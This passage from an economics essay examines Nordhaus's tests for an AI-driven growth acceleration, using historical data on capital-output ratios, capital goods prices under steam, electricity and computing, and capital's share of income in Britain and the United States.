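where $AK/Y$ is the quality-adjusted capital-output ratio. When σ is above one, $\rho$ is positive and the two sides rise together. But capital's share cannot exceed 100%, so the adjusted ratio has a ceiling too. Once it is close to that ceiling, effective capital and output grow at the same rate. The unadjusted ratio, $K/Y$, then falls at the rate at which capital improves, because each machine produces more every year.

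With σ at 1.25, the adjusted ratio would rise about 190-fold before reaching its ceiling, as capital's share went from 35% to 100%. The ratio would therefore rise for decades after an acceleration began, but its growth need not speed up. In the simulation, the ratio rises by 5% a year when output is growing by 20%, because effective capital is growing by 25% (15% from more machines and 10% from better ones). When capital's share was still 35% in the same model, the ratio was rising by at least 6.5% a year, provided that the number of machines was not shrinking.

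At that point in the simulation, the unadjusted ratio is falling by 5% a year. The measured ratio would rise only if statisticians captured more than half of the yearly improvement in machines, so the result depends as much on their methods as on the economy.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab leaves this test out of its indicators because the effect could go in either direction. Its researchers expect that some kinds of capital might accumulate before automation raises output much, and that the capital-output ratio would later fall as each unit of capital produced more. That seems right, so the historical decline in the ratio is weak evidence either way. Without this test, the 2017 list has only two clearly negative results, on productivity and mismeasurement, and both use TFP statistics.

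### Projecting a century ahead

The phrase "100 years or more" comes entirely from the two positive tests. For capital's share of income, Nordhaus extended the trend since 2000 in a straight line, a method he called primitive. This is open to the objection that his own model predicts a curve that gets steeper.

An example gives a sense of how much this matters. Suppose that σ is 1.25, capital improves by 10% a year and the workforce is constant. People save 20% of output, 5% of capital wears out each year, and output starts at half the capital stock. The model then gives roughly the following path:

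| Year | Capital's share of income | Output growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 5% |
| 10 | 42% | 7% |
| 20 | 50% | 9% |
| 30 | 59% | 12% |
| 40 | 69% | 16% |
| 50 | 79% | 24% |

A straight line through the first decade of the capital share reaches 80% after about 62 years, compared with about 51 in the model. If the same proportional error applied to the American projection, the date would move from 2100 to roughly 2085, which is within the 20-year margin. A straight line through the first decade of output growth is far less accurate. It reaches 20% a year after more than a century, compared with about 46 years in the model. Capital's share was therefore a sensible series to extrapolate, and using a straight line is not the main problem.

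The choice of starting year matters much more. If the trend for the whole economy breaks in 1990 instead of 2000, the estimated increase is 0.19 points a year, and capital's share would take over 200 years to reach 80%. With a single trend since 1948, the increase is 0.03 points a year, and reaching 80% would take over a thousand years. The estimate of about a century depends on little more than a decade of data, including the 2008 financial crisis. Nordhaus also did not claim to know why the share had risen.

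The projection for information capital also uses 80% as the threshold, but in the simulation that number was capital's share of income, and all of the capital was information capital from the beginning. The model doesn't imply that growth takes off when information capital reaches 80% of the capital stock. The projected date also depends heavily on the period used. Equipment and intellectual property together would take about 140 years to go from 10.1% to 80% at the average growth rate of 1960–2012, and more than 400 years at the 1990–2012 rate.

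Nordhaus called his conclusion tentative in the 2015 draft and suggested repeating the tests as new data came in. Robin Hanson, in his Overcoming Bias post, instead took the wrong signs as a failure of this particular model and asked whether anyone could find a simple model of an acceleration that fitted the data better.

Even if the model is right, its parameters may change. Trammell and Korinek interpret the scenario as one in which AI makes capital a better substitute for labour, pushing σ above one. If σ is below one until then, better machines hold capital's share down before the change and raise it afterwards. The earlier trend would therefore be of almost no use in predicting when the change will come.

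## Whether new technologies made capital goods cheaper

Computing made equipment much cheaper, by every measure that adjusts for quality. It is far less certain whether steam and electricity did the same, because hardly anyone at the time recorded both what a machine cost and what it could do. Buildings, which make up most of the capital stock, generally did not get cheaper in any of the periods with data.

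### A long American series

Jovanovic and Rousseau reason that if a general-purpose technology is built into equipment, the price of capital goods as a whole should fall faster while the technology spreads. Their series of American equipment prices relative to consumer prices seems to support this. Relative prices fell fastest in 1905–1920, when factories and homes were adopting electricity fastest, and after 1975, when the personal computer arrived.

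They also tracked the prices of three products relative to consumer prices. Electricity and motor vehicles each became about 10 times cheaper over the twentieth century, while computers became about 10,000 times cheaper between 1960 and 1999. A tenfold fall over a century is about 2.3% a year, and a 10,000-fold fall over four decades is about 21% a year, so computers got cheaper roughly ten times as fast as electricity. In the paper's summary, the difference is 100 times or more, apparently because it compares total falls instead of annual rates.

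Some of these numbers are less reliable than they look. Vehicle prices before 1913 are projected backward from the 1913–24 trend. The computer index joins a series that includes mainframes to one that covers only personal computers. Robert Gordon's quality-adjusted equipment prices end in 1983, and the values from then to 1992 are statistical forecasts, so part of the fall after 1975 is extrapolated from earlier data.

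### The price of a kilowatt-hour

The bigger problem is that the series uses the price of electricity as a proxy for equipment prices in 1902–46, so it can't provide independent evidence that electrification made machines cheaper. Jovanovic and Rousseau remark that electricity got cheaper at about the same pace as equipment in general until 1960, but for most of the first half of the century the proxy guarantees this result.

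Wartime inflation makes the fall in 1905–1920 even harder to interpret. American consumer prices doubled between 1914 and 1920, then dropped by about a sixth by 1922. Electricity rates, many of which needed a state commission's approval, were slow to follow. The data are also thin. Jovanovic and Rousseau had electricity prices for 1903, 1907, 1917 and 1922, then for every year from 1926, and filled the gaps by assuming constant growth. Only two of the observed prices fall within the period of steepest decline. The 1920 figure is an interpolated electricity price divided by actual consumer prices at their peak.

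If the price of electricity in cents had not changed between 1917 and 1922, the method would still show a 36% fall in its relative price by 1920, and a third of that fall would be reversed by 1922. So inflation probably explains some of the fall, and partly why it appears to end in 1920.

Inflation does not explain all of the fall in electricity's real price. Power Magazine, citing *The Economist*, reports that American electricity prices fell 6% a year in real terms from 1890 to 1920, or 84% in total. Even if the doubling of consumer prices accounted for a full halving of the real price, electricity would still have become about 70% cheaper. Electricity clearly became much cheaper, but we can infer little from this about the price of the machines that ran on it.

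### What the machines themselves cost

Collins and Williamson (1999), in *Capital Goods Prices, Global Capital Markets and Accumulation*, measured capital goods prices directly rather than through a proxy. For 11 countries, they took the price indexes behind the national accounts for 1870–1950 and divided the capital goods index by the consumer goods index. Nine of the countries also had a separate index for equipment. They used a 1950 comparison to link price levels across countries, but this doesn't affect the trends within each country.

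Between the 1870s and the First World War, equipment got cheaper relative to consumer goods in all nine countries. It fell by about two-thirds in Japan, 36% in Germany, 17% in Britain and 15% in the United States. Around the war the decline slowed, stopped or reversed nearly everywhere. The American figures are awkward for the idea that electrification made equipment cheaper:

| United States (1900 = 100) | Equipment relative to consumer goods | All capital goods relative to consumer goods | All capital goods relative to wages |
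|---|---|---|---|
| 1870–74 | 111 | 89 | 124 |
| 1890–94 | 87 | 90 | 95 |
| 1905–09 | 92 | 100 | 97 |
| 1910–14 | 95 | 99 | 101 |
| 1920–24 | 102 | 110 | 81 |
| 1925–29 | 98 | 106 | 72 |
| 1945–49 | 104 | 119 | 47 |

Relative to consumer goods, equipment was cheapest in the early 1890s, just as the electrification era began, and was 13% more expensive by the late 1920s. Its relative price rose by 10% between 1905–09 and 1920–24, when the electricity-based series fell most steeply. War does not seem to explain the increase. Collins and Williamson found that the world wars moved these relative prices surprisingly little, because the prices of machines and consumer goods rose together.

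These data have the opposite flaw. National statisticians often built their price indexes for capital goods from the cost of inputs such as wages and materials, so they missed gains in the productivity of machine makers as well as improvements in the machines. If equipment really got cheaper by 6% a year for 15 years while its measured price rose by 10% in total, the two series differ by a factor of 2.8, or about 7% a year. For both to be right, the statisticians would have to have missed that much improvement, which is more than twice the error of about 3 percentage points a year that Gordon later found in official American equipment prices for 1947–83. The electricity-based series therefore probably exaggerates how quickly machines got cheaper.

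If the data for the electrification era also had an error of the size Gordon estimated, the measured rise of about 0.35% a year from the early 1890s to the late 1920s would still become a fall of more than 2.5% a year. So the American data are consistent with equipment getting slightly more expensive or getting cheaper almost as fast as it did after 1950.

Relative to the pay of unskilled building labourers, capital goods did not get cheaper between the early 1890s and 1914. They then got 28% cheaper over the next 15 years, or about 2.2% a year. This fall came entirely from rising wages, since capital goods were getting more expensive relative to consumer goods over the same years. Collins and Williamson date the change to the end of mass migration, which had held down the growth of American wages. Firms in the 1920s had a stronger reason to choose machines over workers than before the war,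 but immigration policy may have contributed as much to this as electric motors did.

Across the 11 countries, a 10% lower relative price of capital goods went with an investment share of output about 7% higher, with investment and output both measured at constant prices. The effect of prices is hard to isolate because investment booms also bid up the price of capital goods, which would make investment's response to prices look weaker than it is, and because the regressions leave out demography and policy. The link between capital goods prices and growth in output per person was weaker, and it was statistically significant for equipment but not for capital goods as a whole.

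### Steam

The best data on steam concern the cost of power. Crafts puts the yearly cost of one horsepower in a Lancashire textile mill at £8.0 in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910, a fall of 1.7% a year after adjusting for general prices. In Manchester, the money cost of steam power had barely fallen between 1800 and the late 1830s, while other prices were falling. In the United States, the yearly cost of a horsepower fell by just over 80% between the 1820s and the 1890s, or about 2.3% a year.

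Much of the saving was in fuel. For the same work, Thomas Newcomen's early engines burned about 30 pounds of coal, Watt's engine 12.5, the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century 5, and those of the early twentieth century 2.

Engines were a small part of the cost of power. *Machinery and horsepower prices. 1850* (Ducoing 2018) collects the catalogues of a British machinery merchant, which in 1895 offered a 100-horsepower engine for £525 (£5.25 per horsepower) and a 350-horsepower one for £1,130 (£3.23 per horsepower). If interest and wear came to 15% of the price a year, the engine would account for £0.50 to £0.80 of a total yearly cost of £4 to £8 per horsepower. Boilers and buildings would add to this, but halving the price of the engine would have cut the cost of power by a tenth at most.

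The standard British index of machinery prices, by the economic historian Charles Feinstein, is based on the price of iron, with a small flat allowance for quality. Ducoing finds that iron prices alone account for 84% of its variation from 1886 to 1933. The index therefore reflects improvements in ironmaking but misses nearly all the improvements engineers made in designing and building machines. Collins and Williamson took their British equipment prices for the years before 1920 from Feinstein's work, so the 17% fall they find has the same problem.

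American price data go back further. Williamson (1974), in *Watersheds and Turning Points*, compared the price of all capital goods with the price of national output from 1839 to 1953. The ratio fell by 16% between 1859 and 1869–78, with equipment falling far more than buildings, and Williamson found no comparable drop in the rest of the data. The timing of the fall fits steam well, since steam overtook water power in American industry during the same period.

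Williamson, however, attributes the fall in the relative price of capital goods to the Civil War. To pay for the war, the North imposed high tariffs that protected consumer manufactures such as textiles much more than machinery. The tariffs raised the prices of shirts and shoes, which made machines cheaper by comparison. He presents this as a conjecture, but the later 11-country data give it some support, since higher tariffs also went with cheaper capital goods relative to consumer goods. A change in tax policy may therefore have caused much of the price decline that looks like an effect of technology.

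In the same series, capital goods become 30% more expensive relative to output between 1899–1908 and 1919–28. Most of the increase comes in a single step, where Williamson switches from one scholar's estimates to another's, so it may partly reflect the splice. A real increase that large would count heavily against the idea that electrification made capital goods cheaper. But the American series in Collins and Williamson, which uses a single source throughout and compares capital goods with consumer goods, rises by only about 7–10% over roughly the same years.

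### Measuring a better computer

Computing is the one case in which statisticians systematically adjusted prices for quality as the technology spread. Suppose a shop sells a computer with 8 gigabytes of memory for $800 and one with 16 for $1,000. The next year it sells a 16-gigabyte model for $800 and a 32-gigabyte model for $1,000. The average price has not changed, but the price of the 16-gigabyte model has fallen by 20%. Comparing the prices of the same model over time is called the matched-model method.

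Now suppose that next year the shop sells only one computer, with 32 gigabytes of memory, for $1,000. No model is on sale in both years, so there are no prices to match. A hedonic index instead uses the first year's prices, in which doubling the memory added 25% to the price rather than doubling it. By that pattern, a 32-gigabyte computer would have cost $1,250 in the first year, so the quality-adjusted price has again fallen by 20%.

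With many models and several features, statisticians estimate the pattern by regression. Edquist (2008), in *Does Hedonic Price Indexing Change Our Interpretation of Economic History?*, did this for electric motors, with 2,121 entries from the price lists of firms selling in Sweden in 1900–35. For each pair of neighbouring years in the data, he estimated

$$\ln(\text{price}) = c + a_1\ln(\text{speed}) + a_2\ln(\text{power}) + a_3\ln(\text{voltage}) + b\,D$$

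where $D$ is zero in the earlier year and one in the later. The coefficient $b$ captures the change in price that speed, power and voltage do not explain, and $e^b - 1$ is the quality-adjusted price change between the two years.

Motor prices fell by 2.6% a year relative to producer prices over the whole period, and by 4.8% a year in 1920–29. This is the most direct evidence that electrification made its own equipment cheaper, but the decline was very uneven. In 1917 alone, motor prices more than doubled relative to other producer prices, in the middle of the years when the American electricity-based series was falling fastest. In 1925 the main manufacturers formed a cartel, and the relative price jumped by 16%. The data are list prices, mostly from one large company, ASEA, and every model has the same weight regardless of how many were sold.

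Sceptics suspected that hedonic methods had exaggerated the fall in computer prices. Edquist's work allows a partial test, because he also calculated a matched-model index for the motors. The hedonic index fell faster, but only by one percentage point a year. When the same method is used for both technologies, computer prices still fell much faster than motor prices. American desktop computers got cheaper by about 30% a year in 1976–99. The choice of method matters more for computers. In one French comparison, the two methods differed by 28 percentage points a year, perhaps because models changed so quickly that few could be matched.

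Hedonic indexes omit any product characteristic that nobody measured, such as reliability. When competition is weak, a falling price may also reflect thinner profit margins instead of better technology. Neither problem could plausibly produce a decline of 30% a year for more than two decades.

The decline in computer prices also sped up temporarily, in 1994–99. But a few years of faster price declines for one product is much less than the lasting acceleration across all capital goods that Nordhaus tested for.

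### How much growth came from cheaper equipment

Gordon's *The Measurement of Durable Goods Prices* (1990) extended quality adjustment from computers to the rest of American equipment, including aircraft, tractors and electricity generators. The adjustment lowered measured equipment inflation by about 3 percentage points a year. Equipment prices had appeared to roughly keep up with consumer prices, but the adjusted prices fell steadily relative to them.

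Jeremy Greenwood, Zvi Hercowitz and Per Krusell used Gordon's prices in *Long-Run Implications of Investment-Specific Technological Change* (1997) to estimate how much of post-war American growth came from cheaper and better equipment. Equipment got cheaper relative to consumer goods by a little over 3% a year. In their model, a given amount of saving therefore buys about 3% more equipment each year, on top of whatever growth there is in saving. If output per hour grows at the rate $g$, equipment per hour grows at $g + q$, where $q$ is the rate at which equipment gets cheaper, and structures per hour grow at $g$. With no other technical progress,

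$$g = \alpha_e(g + q) + \alpha_s g \quad\Rightarrow\quad g = \frac{\alpha_e}{1-\alpha_e-\alpha_s}\,q$$

where $\alpha_e$ and $\alpha_s$ are the shares of income that go to equipment and structures. With shares of 17% and 13%, and $q$ at 3.2%, cheaper equipment adds about 0.8 percentage points a year to growth. They concluded that it accounted for about 60% of post-war growth in output per hour.

That is far more than ordinary growth accounts would credit to equipment makers, because the model also counts the extra investment that cheaper equipment makes possible. Growth accounts record that investment as capital deepening. Without Gordon's correction, most of the fall in equipment prices disappears, and the model would attribute much more of the growth to general technical progress.

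The model also assumes that capital's share of income is constant, so equipment can get cheaper for decades, and contribute most of the growth in productivity, without changing that share. A steady 3% decline in equipment prices produces steady growth, so growth would speed up only if prices fell faster.

More recent data, by contrast, show equipment getting much cheaper. In a 2019 article on the economics site VoxEU, economists at the International Monetary Fund report that the price of machinery and equipment in advanced economies had fallen about 60% relative to consumption since 1990, and the price of computing equipment about 90%. They saw signs that the decline had slowed or stopped. They attribute more than half of the fall in 2000–2011 to international trade, which cut prices directly and also made manufacturers more productive. Even in the computer era, then, falling equipment prices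 do not reflect technology alone.

Firms responded by buying more machinery, but by proportionally less than the price fell. The fund estimates from country and industry data that a 1% fall in the relative price raised real investment, as a share of real output, by 0.2–0.5%. With a response that small, firms spend a smaller share of output on machinery as it gets cheaper.

### Why the average barely moves

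Computers were too small a part of Nordhaus's capital stock to move its average price much. The table shows how little they matter, using weights close to his for 2012 and round numbers for the price changes:

| Kind of capital | Weight | Yearly price change | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 0.5% | −20% | −0.10 points |
| Other equipment and intellectual property | 21.5% | −1% | −0.22 points |
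| Structures | 78% | +1% | +0.78 points |
| All capital | 100% | | +0.46 points |

Computer prices fall by 20% a year, but the average price of capital still rises. A 1% rise in building prices raises the average almost eight times as much as the fall in computer prices lowers it. Computers would have to make up nearly 3% of all capital to keep the average steady.

Computers make up a larger share of the capital stock if software is counted with them and housing is left out of the total. Jovanovic and Rousseau measured it this way, and the share was still below 9% in 2003. Even that is an overstatement, because they valued everything at 1996 prices and computers and software were quickly getting cheaper. Steam engines also made up a small share in their early decades, at only about 1.5% of the British capital stock in 1830.

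Weighting by value understates what computers contribute to production, because their yearly cost is high relative to their price. If computers make up 50 cents of $100 of capital, and using them costs 40% of their price each year, like the server in the earlier rental-price example, they must earn 20 cents a year. If the other capital earns 10%, or $9.95, computers account for about 2% of all capital income, four times their share of the capital stock. With these weights, the fall in computer prices would lower the average by 0.4 points a year instead of 0.1.

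## Whether capital's share of income rose

Capital's share of income rose in Britain during industrialisation, and perhaps in the United States before about 1870. It fell or held steady while American factories switched to electricity, then rose in the computer era, mostly after 2000. It is not clear that cheaper machines caused any of these increases. The older figures are rough because nobody recorded profits for a whole nineteenth-century economy. Historians infer them from wages, rents and interest rates, and different methods can give opposite trends.

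### Engels' pause

In 1845 Friedrich Engels wrote that English industrialists were growing rich while their workers stayed poor. In *Engels' pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen found much the same pattern in modern estimates. British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 12%. Over the next sixty years, real wages rose by 123% and output per worker by 90%.

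Allen had no direct figures for profits, so he multiplied average earnings by the number of workers and average rent by the area of farmland, subtracted both from national output, and counted the rest as profits. By this estimate, capital's share of income rose from about 20% in the late eighteenth century to over 40% in the mid-nineteenth, then stayed near that level until the First World War. The yearly return on capital rose from about 10% to over 20%.

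Profits are calculated as what is left of output after wages and rents, so errors in any of those figures end up in profits. Allen deducted a salary for the work of business owners, but anything they earned beyond that, through skill or luck, counts as capital income along with the return on machines and buildings. Company records give his profit rates some support. Wool and worsted firms earned 12–16% on their capital in the 1850s, and since about half of that capital was credit to customers, he estimates that their buildings and machines earned over 20%.

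Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, kept Allen's data on money wages but used newer estimates of output and prices, which removed part of the gap between wages and output. In the new data, output per worker rose by about 38% between 1780 and 1840. Crafts found that even Allen's own sources imply a rise of 39% rather than 46%.

The choice of price index made a bigger difference. Labour's share is the wage bill divided by the value of output, so both have to be adjusted for the same prices. Allen adjusted wages for the cost of living but output for the price of output, which fell relative to the cost of living because cotton cloth and other British exports were getting much cheaper. Between 1800 and 1830, output per worker grew by 0.31% a year. Earnings grew by 0.15% a year relative to the cost of living but by 0.59% relative to the price of output, so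 labour's share rose even though workers could buy little more than before.

On Crafts's figures, labour's share of income rose from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860. Capital's share still rose over the longer period, but its gain came from landowners' share.

| Estimate | Years | Labour | Land | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen (2009) | 1770 to 1860 | 56.5% to 44.4% | 21.7% to 8.5% | 21.8% to 47.1% |
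| Crafts | 1770 to 1860 | 61.0% to 60.2% | 21.8% to 8.5% | 17.2% to 31.3% |
| Gregory Clark (2010) | 1770 to 1860 | 58.4% to 65.1% | 20.2% to 7.7% | 21.5% to 27.2% |
| Allen (2019) | 1759 to 1867 | 59.1% to 55.1% | 26.6% to 6.3% | 14.3% to 38.6% |

Allen had some answers to his critics. He also calculated labour's share in current prices, which avoids mismatched price indexes, and the share still fell, from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. That calculation depends on older estimates of national income, so the dispute is partly about how much Britain produced. Clark thinks that workers gained most from industrialisation, but Allen objects that Clark estimated property income from newly signed leases, whose rents rose well above average rents during the inflation of the Napoleonic Wars. Allen also found that using Clark's wage data shrinks the pause but does not remove it.

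Even so, Allen's 2009 estimate for 1860 is an outlier. His 2019 estimates, which use contemporary tables of social classes and their incomes, show labour's share falling by only four percentage points in a century. When he fitted a growth model to the 2009 data, he set the shares for 1860 at 58% for labour and 32% for capital, which is close to Crafts's estimate and far from his own series. Most likely, capital's share rose by ten points or more while labour's changed little.

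American estimates usually count land as capital. If we do the same for Britain, Crafts's figures show property owners receiving 39% of income in 1770 and 40% in 1860.

The timing of the rise also doesn't fit the spread of steam well. In Crafts's estimates, capital's share rose by 14.1 percentage points, 8.7 of them before 1800, when steam was still a minor source of power. The share was slightly lower in 1850 than in 1800, then jumped by seven points in a decade, which probably reflects the quality of the data more than a real change in the 1850s. As late as 1830, income from steam engines was only 0.4% of national income. In Allen's series, capital's share stopped rising in the middle of the century, just as steam began to spread quickly.

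The labour share can stay stable while some workers suffer severe losses. The number of handloom weavers in Britain fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. Their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to a peak of 276 pence in 1805, then fell back to 75 pence by 1830. Crafts argues that other jobs grew quickly enough to keep wages as a whole in step with output.

### A rising share without cheap capital

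Even if Allen's larger estimate of the increase in capital's share is right, the increase would be poor evidence for the mechanism in the growth models, because he explains it in nearly the opposite way.

In his model, labour and capital are very poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.2 in 1810. New technology let each worker produce more, but only with a mill or a loom, and each new industrial job also required housing and streets in a growing town. Capital was scarce, so its return rose. If capital becomes twice as expensive relative to labour and σ is 0.2, firms cut capital per worker by only 13%, and their spending on capital rises by 74% relative to the wage bill.

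The high profits eventually ended the scarcity of capital. Allen estimates that capitalists saved about 20% of their income and landlords about 14%, while workers on average saved nothing. As income shifted to capitalists, the country invested more, and by the middle of the century there was enough capital for wages to grow in line with output.

Capital's share rises in Nordhaus's model because capital is cheap and plentiful and firms can easily substitute it for workers. In Allen's model, the share rises because capital is scarce and firms cannot do without it. That second kind of rise ends once capital is no longer scarce, so it is not a reason to expect growth to take off.

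Allen chose the model's parameters to match the income shares he assumed for 1770 and 1860, so the figure of 0.2 isn't an independent measurement. The better evidence for the model is that it gets the timing between those years roughly right, including when wages began to catch up.

### The United States before electrification

The longest American series comes from the economic historian Paul David. Abramovitz (1993), in *The Search for the Sources of Growth*, sets it beside later estimates, which draw on the work of the economist John Kendrick and on Bureau of Labor Statistics data:

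| Capital's share of gross income | David | Kendrick | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1835 | 32% | | |
| 1835–1855 | 38% | | |
| 1855–1871 | 46% | | |
| 1871–1890 | 45% | | |
| 1890–1905 | 46% | 44% | |
| 1905–1927 | 46% | 40% | |
| 1929–1948 | | 38% | |
| 1948–1966 | | 32% | 37% |
| 1966–1989 | | | 35% |

A rise of 14 percentage points between the early nineteenth century and the 1860s is larger than anything in the computer era. But David did not get it from records of what capital earned. He took the value of the capital stock, assumed that it earned the market interest rate plus depreciation, and divided by income:

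$$\text{capital share} = (\text{interest} + \text{depreciation}) \times \frac{K}{Y}$$

Between 1800 and 1890 the capital-output ratio rose by 48% and the estimated capital share by 41%. Nearly all of the increase in the share therefore comes from the growth of capital relative to output, since the assumed return hardly changed. If the true return fell as capital became more plentiful, the share rose by less than estimated, and interest rates might not show that fall.

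The method also counts everything that business owners earned above the market interest rate as labour income, while Allen's method counts most of it as capital income. The British and American figures for the same decade therefore use different definitions of capital's share.

Abramovitz takes the increase as a sign that nineteenth-century technology needed a lot of capital. The studies he cites estimate σ at far below one, about 0.3 for American companies in 1900–1960. If σ was that low and technology favoured neither input, the rapid growth of capital per worker should have reduced capital's share. The share rose, so he infers that new techniques were raising the demand for capital faster than savers supplied it. His main example is the railway. By 1890, the structures and equipment of American railways were worth 62% more than those of manufacturing, mining and other industry combined.

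Railways, which ran on steam, are the best case for saying that steam raised capital's share anywhere. But they would have raised it by creating new uses for capital, not by making capital cheaper while the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor (σ) was above one.

Estimates that start from wages do not show the same increase in capital's share. Budd (1960) found in *Factor Shares, 1850-1910* that wages and salaries made up 41.5% of private income in 1850, 41.1% in 1870 and 47.0% in 1910. David's series shows capital's share rising by about eight percentage points between 1850 and 1870.

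To include the self-employed, Budd assumed that they earned as much from their work as employees in the same sector. If $w$ is the share of wages in income and $t$ is the fraction of workers who are employees, then labour's share, including the self-employed, is

$$s = \frac{w}{t}$$

Labour's share can be estimated by dividing wages' share of income by the fraction of workers who are employees. If wages make up 40% of income and two-thirds of workers are employees, labour's share is 60%. When this calculation is done separately for farming and the rest of the economy, Budd's figures imply that labour received about 68% of private income in 1870, 73% in 1890 and 65% in 1910, with no steady trend.

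The method fails for 1850. Hired hands made up about 22% of farm workers and received 31.5% of farm income. Paying all farm workers at the same rate would have taken roughly 145% of farm income. Either the data are wrong, or farmers accepted much less than a hired hand's pay in return for working for themselves. Budd acknowledged the second possibility in general terms, and warned that his figures for 1850 and 1860 were less reliable than the later ones.

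Other ways of dividing this income are no less arbitrary. The economist Simon Kuznets counted all of it as labour income, which treats a farmer's land as if it earned nothing. Another option is to estimate a rent for the land and equipment and give the remainder to labour. For American farming in 1910–46, labour's average share was 60% by that method, against 62% when the farmers' wages were estimated directly. The trends were also similar, although the estimates for particular years often differed. The choice probably matters less for the twentieth century than for 1850, for which the wage estimates are so uncertain.

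Budd took his nonfarm figures from estimates that Willford King published in 1915. Lebergott (1964), in *Factor Shares in the Long Term*, found strange results in those estimates, which implied that a farmer earned $190 in 1870 while a farmhand earned $240. For trade, finance and other services, which made up 30% of national product by 1910, King had assumed that output was proportional to the urban population multiplied by average income. Lebergott saw "very little" reason to believe that the wage share had been stable before 1919, and there is just as little reason to believe that it rose or fell.

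### Electrification

The data are somewhat better for the electrification era (about 1894 to 1929), and none of the series shows capital's share rising. David's estimate is 46% both before and after 1905. Kendrick's falls from 44% in 1890–1905 to 40% in 1905–1927, when factories were adopting electric motors fastest. It keeps falling into the 1950s.

The fall is somewhat uncertain. Kendrick's early figures exclude depreciation, so Abramovitz added the same nine percentage points to every year before 1929. If depreciation took a growing part of income as short-lived machinery replaced buildings, the true gross share fell by less. Lebergott also objected to the inclusion of an estimated rent on owner-occupied homes and to the way Kendrick divided the income of the self-employed. But only a large error could turn the decline into a significant increase.

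One explanation is that industry needed less capital for each unit of output. The capital-output ratio fell by about 48% between 1890 and 1966. Abramovitz cites David's argument that electric power contributed to the fall by saving capital.

Another explanation is that capital changed form. According to David (2004), *The Tale of Two Traverses*, American innovation mostly raised the demand for buildings and machines in the nineteenth century, then shifted towards education and research in the twentieth. The yearly cost of schooling, including the wages students gave up, rose from about 2% of national product in 1900 to more than 13% later in the century. National accounts record the return on an engineer's education as wages, so the measured capital share can fall even as an economy comes to depend more on capital in the broad sense.

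Capital's share of income did not rise during electrification, the standard example of a technology that transformed production. This weakens the case for using the share as a warning sign of an AI growth acceleration.

### Computing

Eden and Gaggl (2017), in *On the Welfare Implications of Automation*, put labour's share of American income at 63.6% in 1950, 63.0% in 1967 and 57.1% in 2013. Most of the fall came after 2000. It is small compared with the changes David estimated for the nineteenth century, but the data are much better. Economists have proposed at least half a dozen explanations for the fall.

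Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman's *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014) offers the explanation closest to Nordhaus's mechanism. They found that since 1975 labour's share of corporate income had fallen by about five percentage points worldwide, and investment goods had become about 25% cheaper relative to consumer goods. Across countries, labour's share had fallen further where investment goods had become cheaper faster. From this they estimated that σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, was about 1.25.

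With that value of σ, a 1% fall in the cost of capital relative to output raises capital's share by about 0.25%. A 25% fall raises it by about 7%, for example from 36% to 38.7%. That rise of 2.7 points is roughly half of the five points. With σ at 0.8, the same 25% fall would have lowered capital's share by two points.

There is at least as much evidence against the claim that σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, is above one as there is for it. The estimates in the older American studies that Abramovitz cites are all well below one. The International Monetary Fund also estimates that investment responds weakly to cheaper machinery, which suggests a value below one.

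Eden and Gaggl looked directly at which kinds of capital received the extra income. They assumed that a dollar invested in any kind of capital earns the same return after depreciation and changes in its price. The rental prices that this implies give the income of each kind of capital:

| Share of American income | 1967 | 2013 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and communication technology | 1.2% | 4.1% | +2.9 points |
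| All other capital | 35.8% | 38.9% | +3.1 points |
| Routine occupations | 37.3% | 20.7% | −16.6 points |
| Non-routine occupations | 25.8% | 36.4% | +10.6 points |

Information capital gained nearly half of the share of income that labour lost. Its price was falling steeply at the time, as one would expect if the elasticity of substitution (σ) between information capital and other inputs were above one. This accounting doesn't explain why the income shifted, but when Eden and Gaggl fitted a production model to the data, they also attributed about half of the decline in labour's share to information technology.

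The table also shows that much more income moved between groups of workers than from workers to capital. The share of income going to routine occupations, which include most clerical, sales and factory jobs, fell by almost half. Managers, professionals and service workers received most of the difference. Eden and Gaggl doubt that automation alone could have caused this shift, because routine and non-routine workers would have to be implausibly good substitutes for each other.

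The rest of capital's gain came mainly after 2001, and all of it went to structures and housing. Matthew Rognlie's *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* (2015), which measures capital income after depreciation, similarly found that the long-run increase since 1948 came entirely from housing. In the rest of the economy, capital's net share fell and then recovered. Higher rents on houses, including the rent that statisticians assume homeowners pay themselves, have little to do with machines replacing workers. But housing cannot explain what Karabarbounis and Neiman found, because companies own few homes.

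Subtracting depreciation from capital income matters when capital wears out faster. Gross capital income includes the money a firm needs to replace its old computers, although that money makes the firm's owners no richer. In *labor share research*, a public compilation of American national accounts data, employees' pay fell from 58.4% of gross domestic income in 1970 to 51.9% in 2024, while depreciation rose from 12.8% to 16.5%.

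### Changes in the accounts

Some of the decline in labor's share may come from a change in definitions. American statisticians used to treat a firm's spending on software and research as a running cost, like electricity. They began counting software as investment in 1999 and research in 2013, and revised earlier years to match.

A firm that produces goods worth 100 and pays 60 in wages, including 5 to programmers who write software for its own use, has a labour share of 60% under the old accounting rules. The new rules also count the software as output, so the firm's measured output rises to 105 and its labour share falls to 57.1%, although nothing about the firm has changed. As spending on software and research grows relative to the rest of the economy, the new rules lower the measured labour share further.

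In *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng (2020) found that counting intellectual property products as capital explains the entire fall in labour's share in the American national accounts since 1929. Labour's share shows no downward trend under the old accounting rules, which treated spending on these products as a business expense.

This does not make the fall in labour's share an illusion, because software is a durable asset and the old rules left out investment in it. The weak point is the assumption that all of the extra income belongs to capital, since some of it may go to the founders and engineers who created the asset. The finding overlaps with Eden and Gaggl's, because their information capital includes software. Both attribute the falling labour share to the growth of intangible and digital assets, but Koh and colleagues'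 work shows how much the result depends on a bookkeeping rule.

The self-employed are hard to account for here too. For its headline measure, the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that they earn the same per hour as employees, which is essentially Budd's method. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin's *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (2013) attributes about a third of the published decline to this assumption.

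### Market power and slower growth

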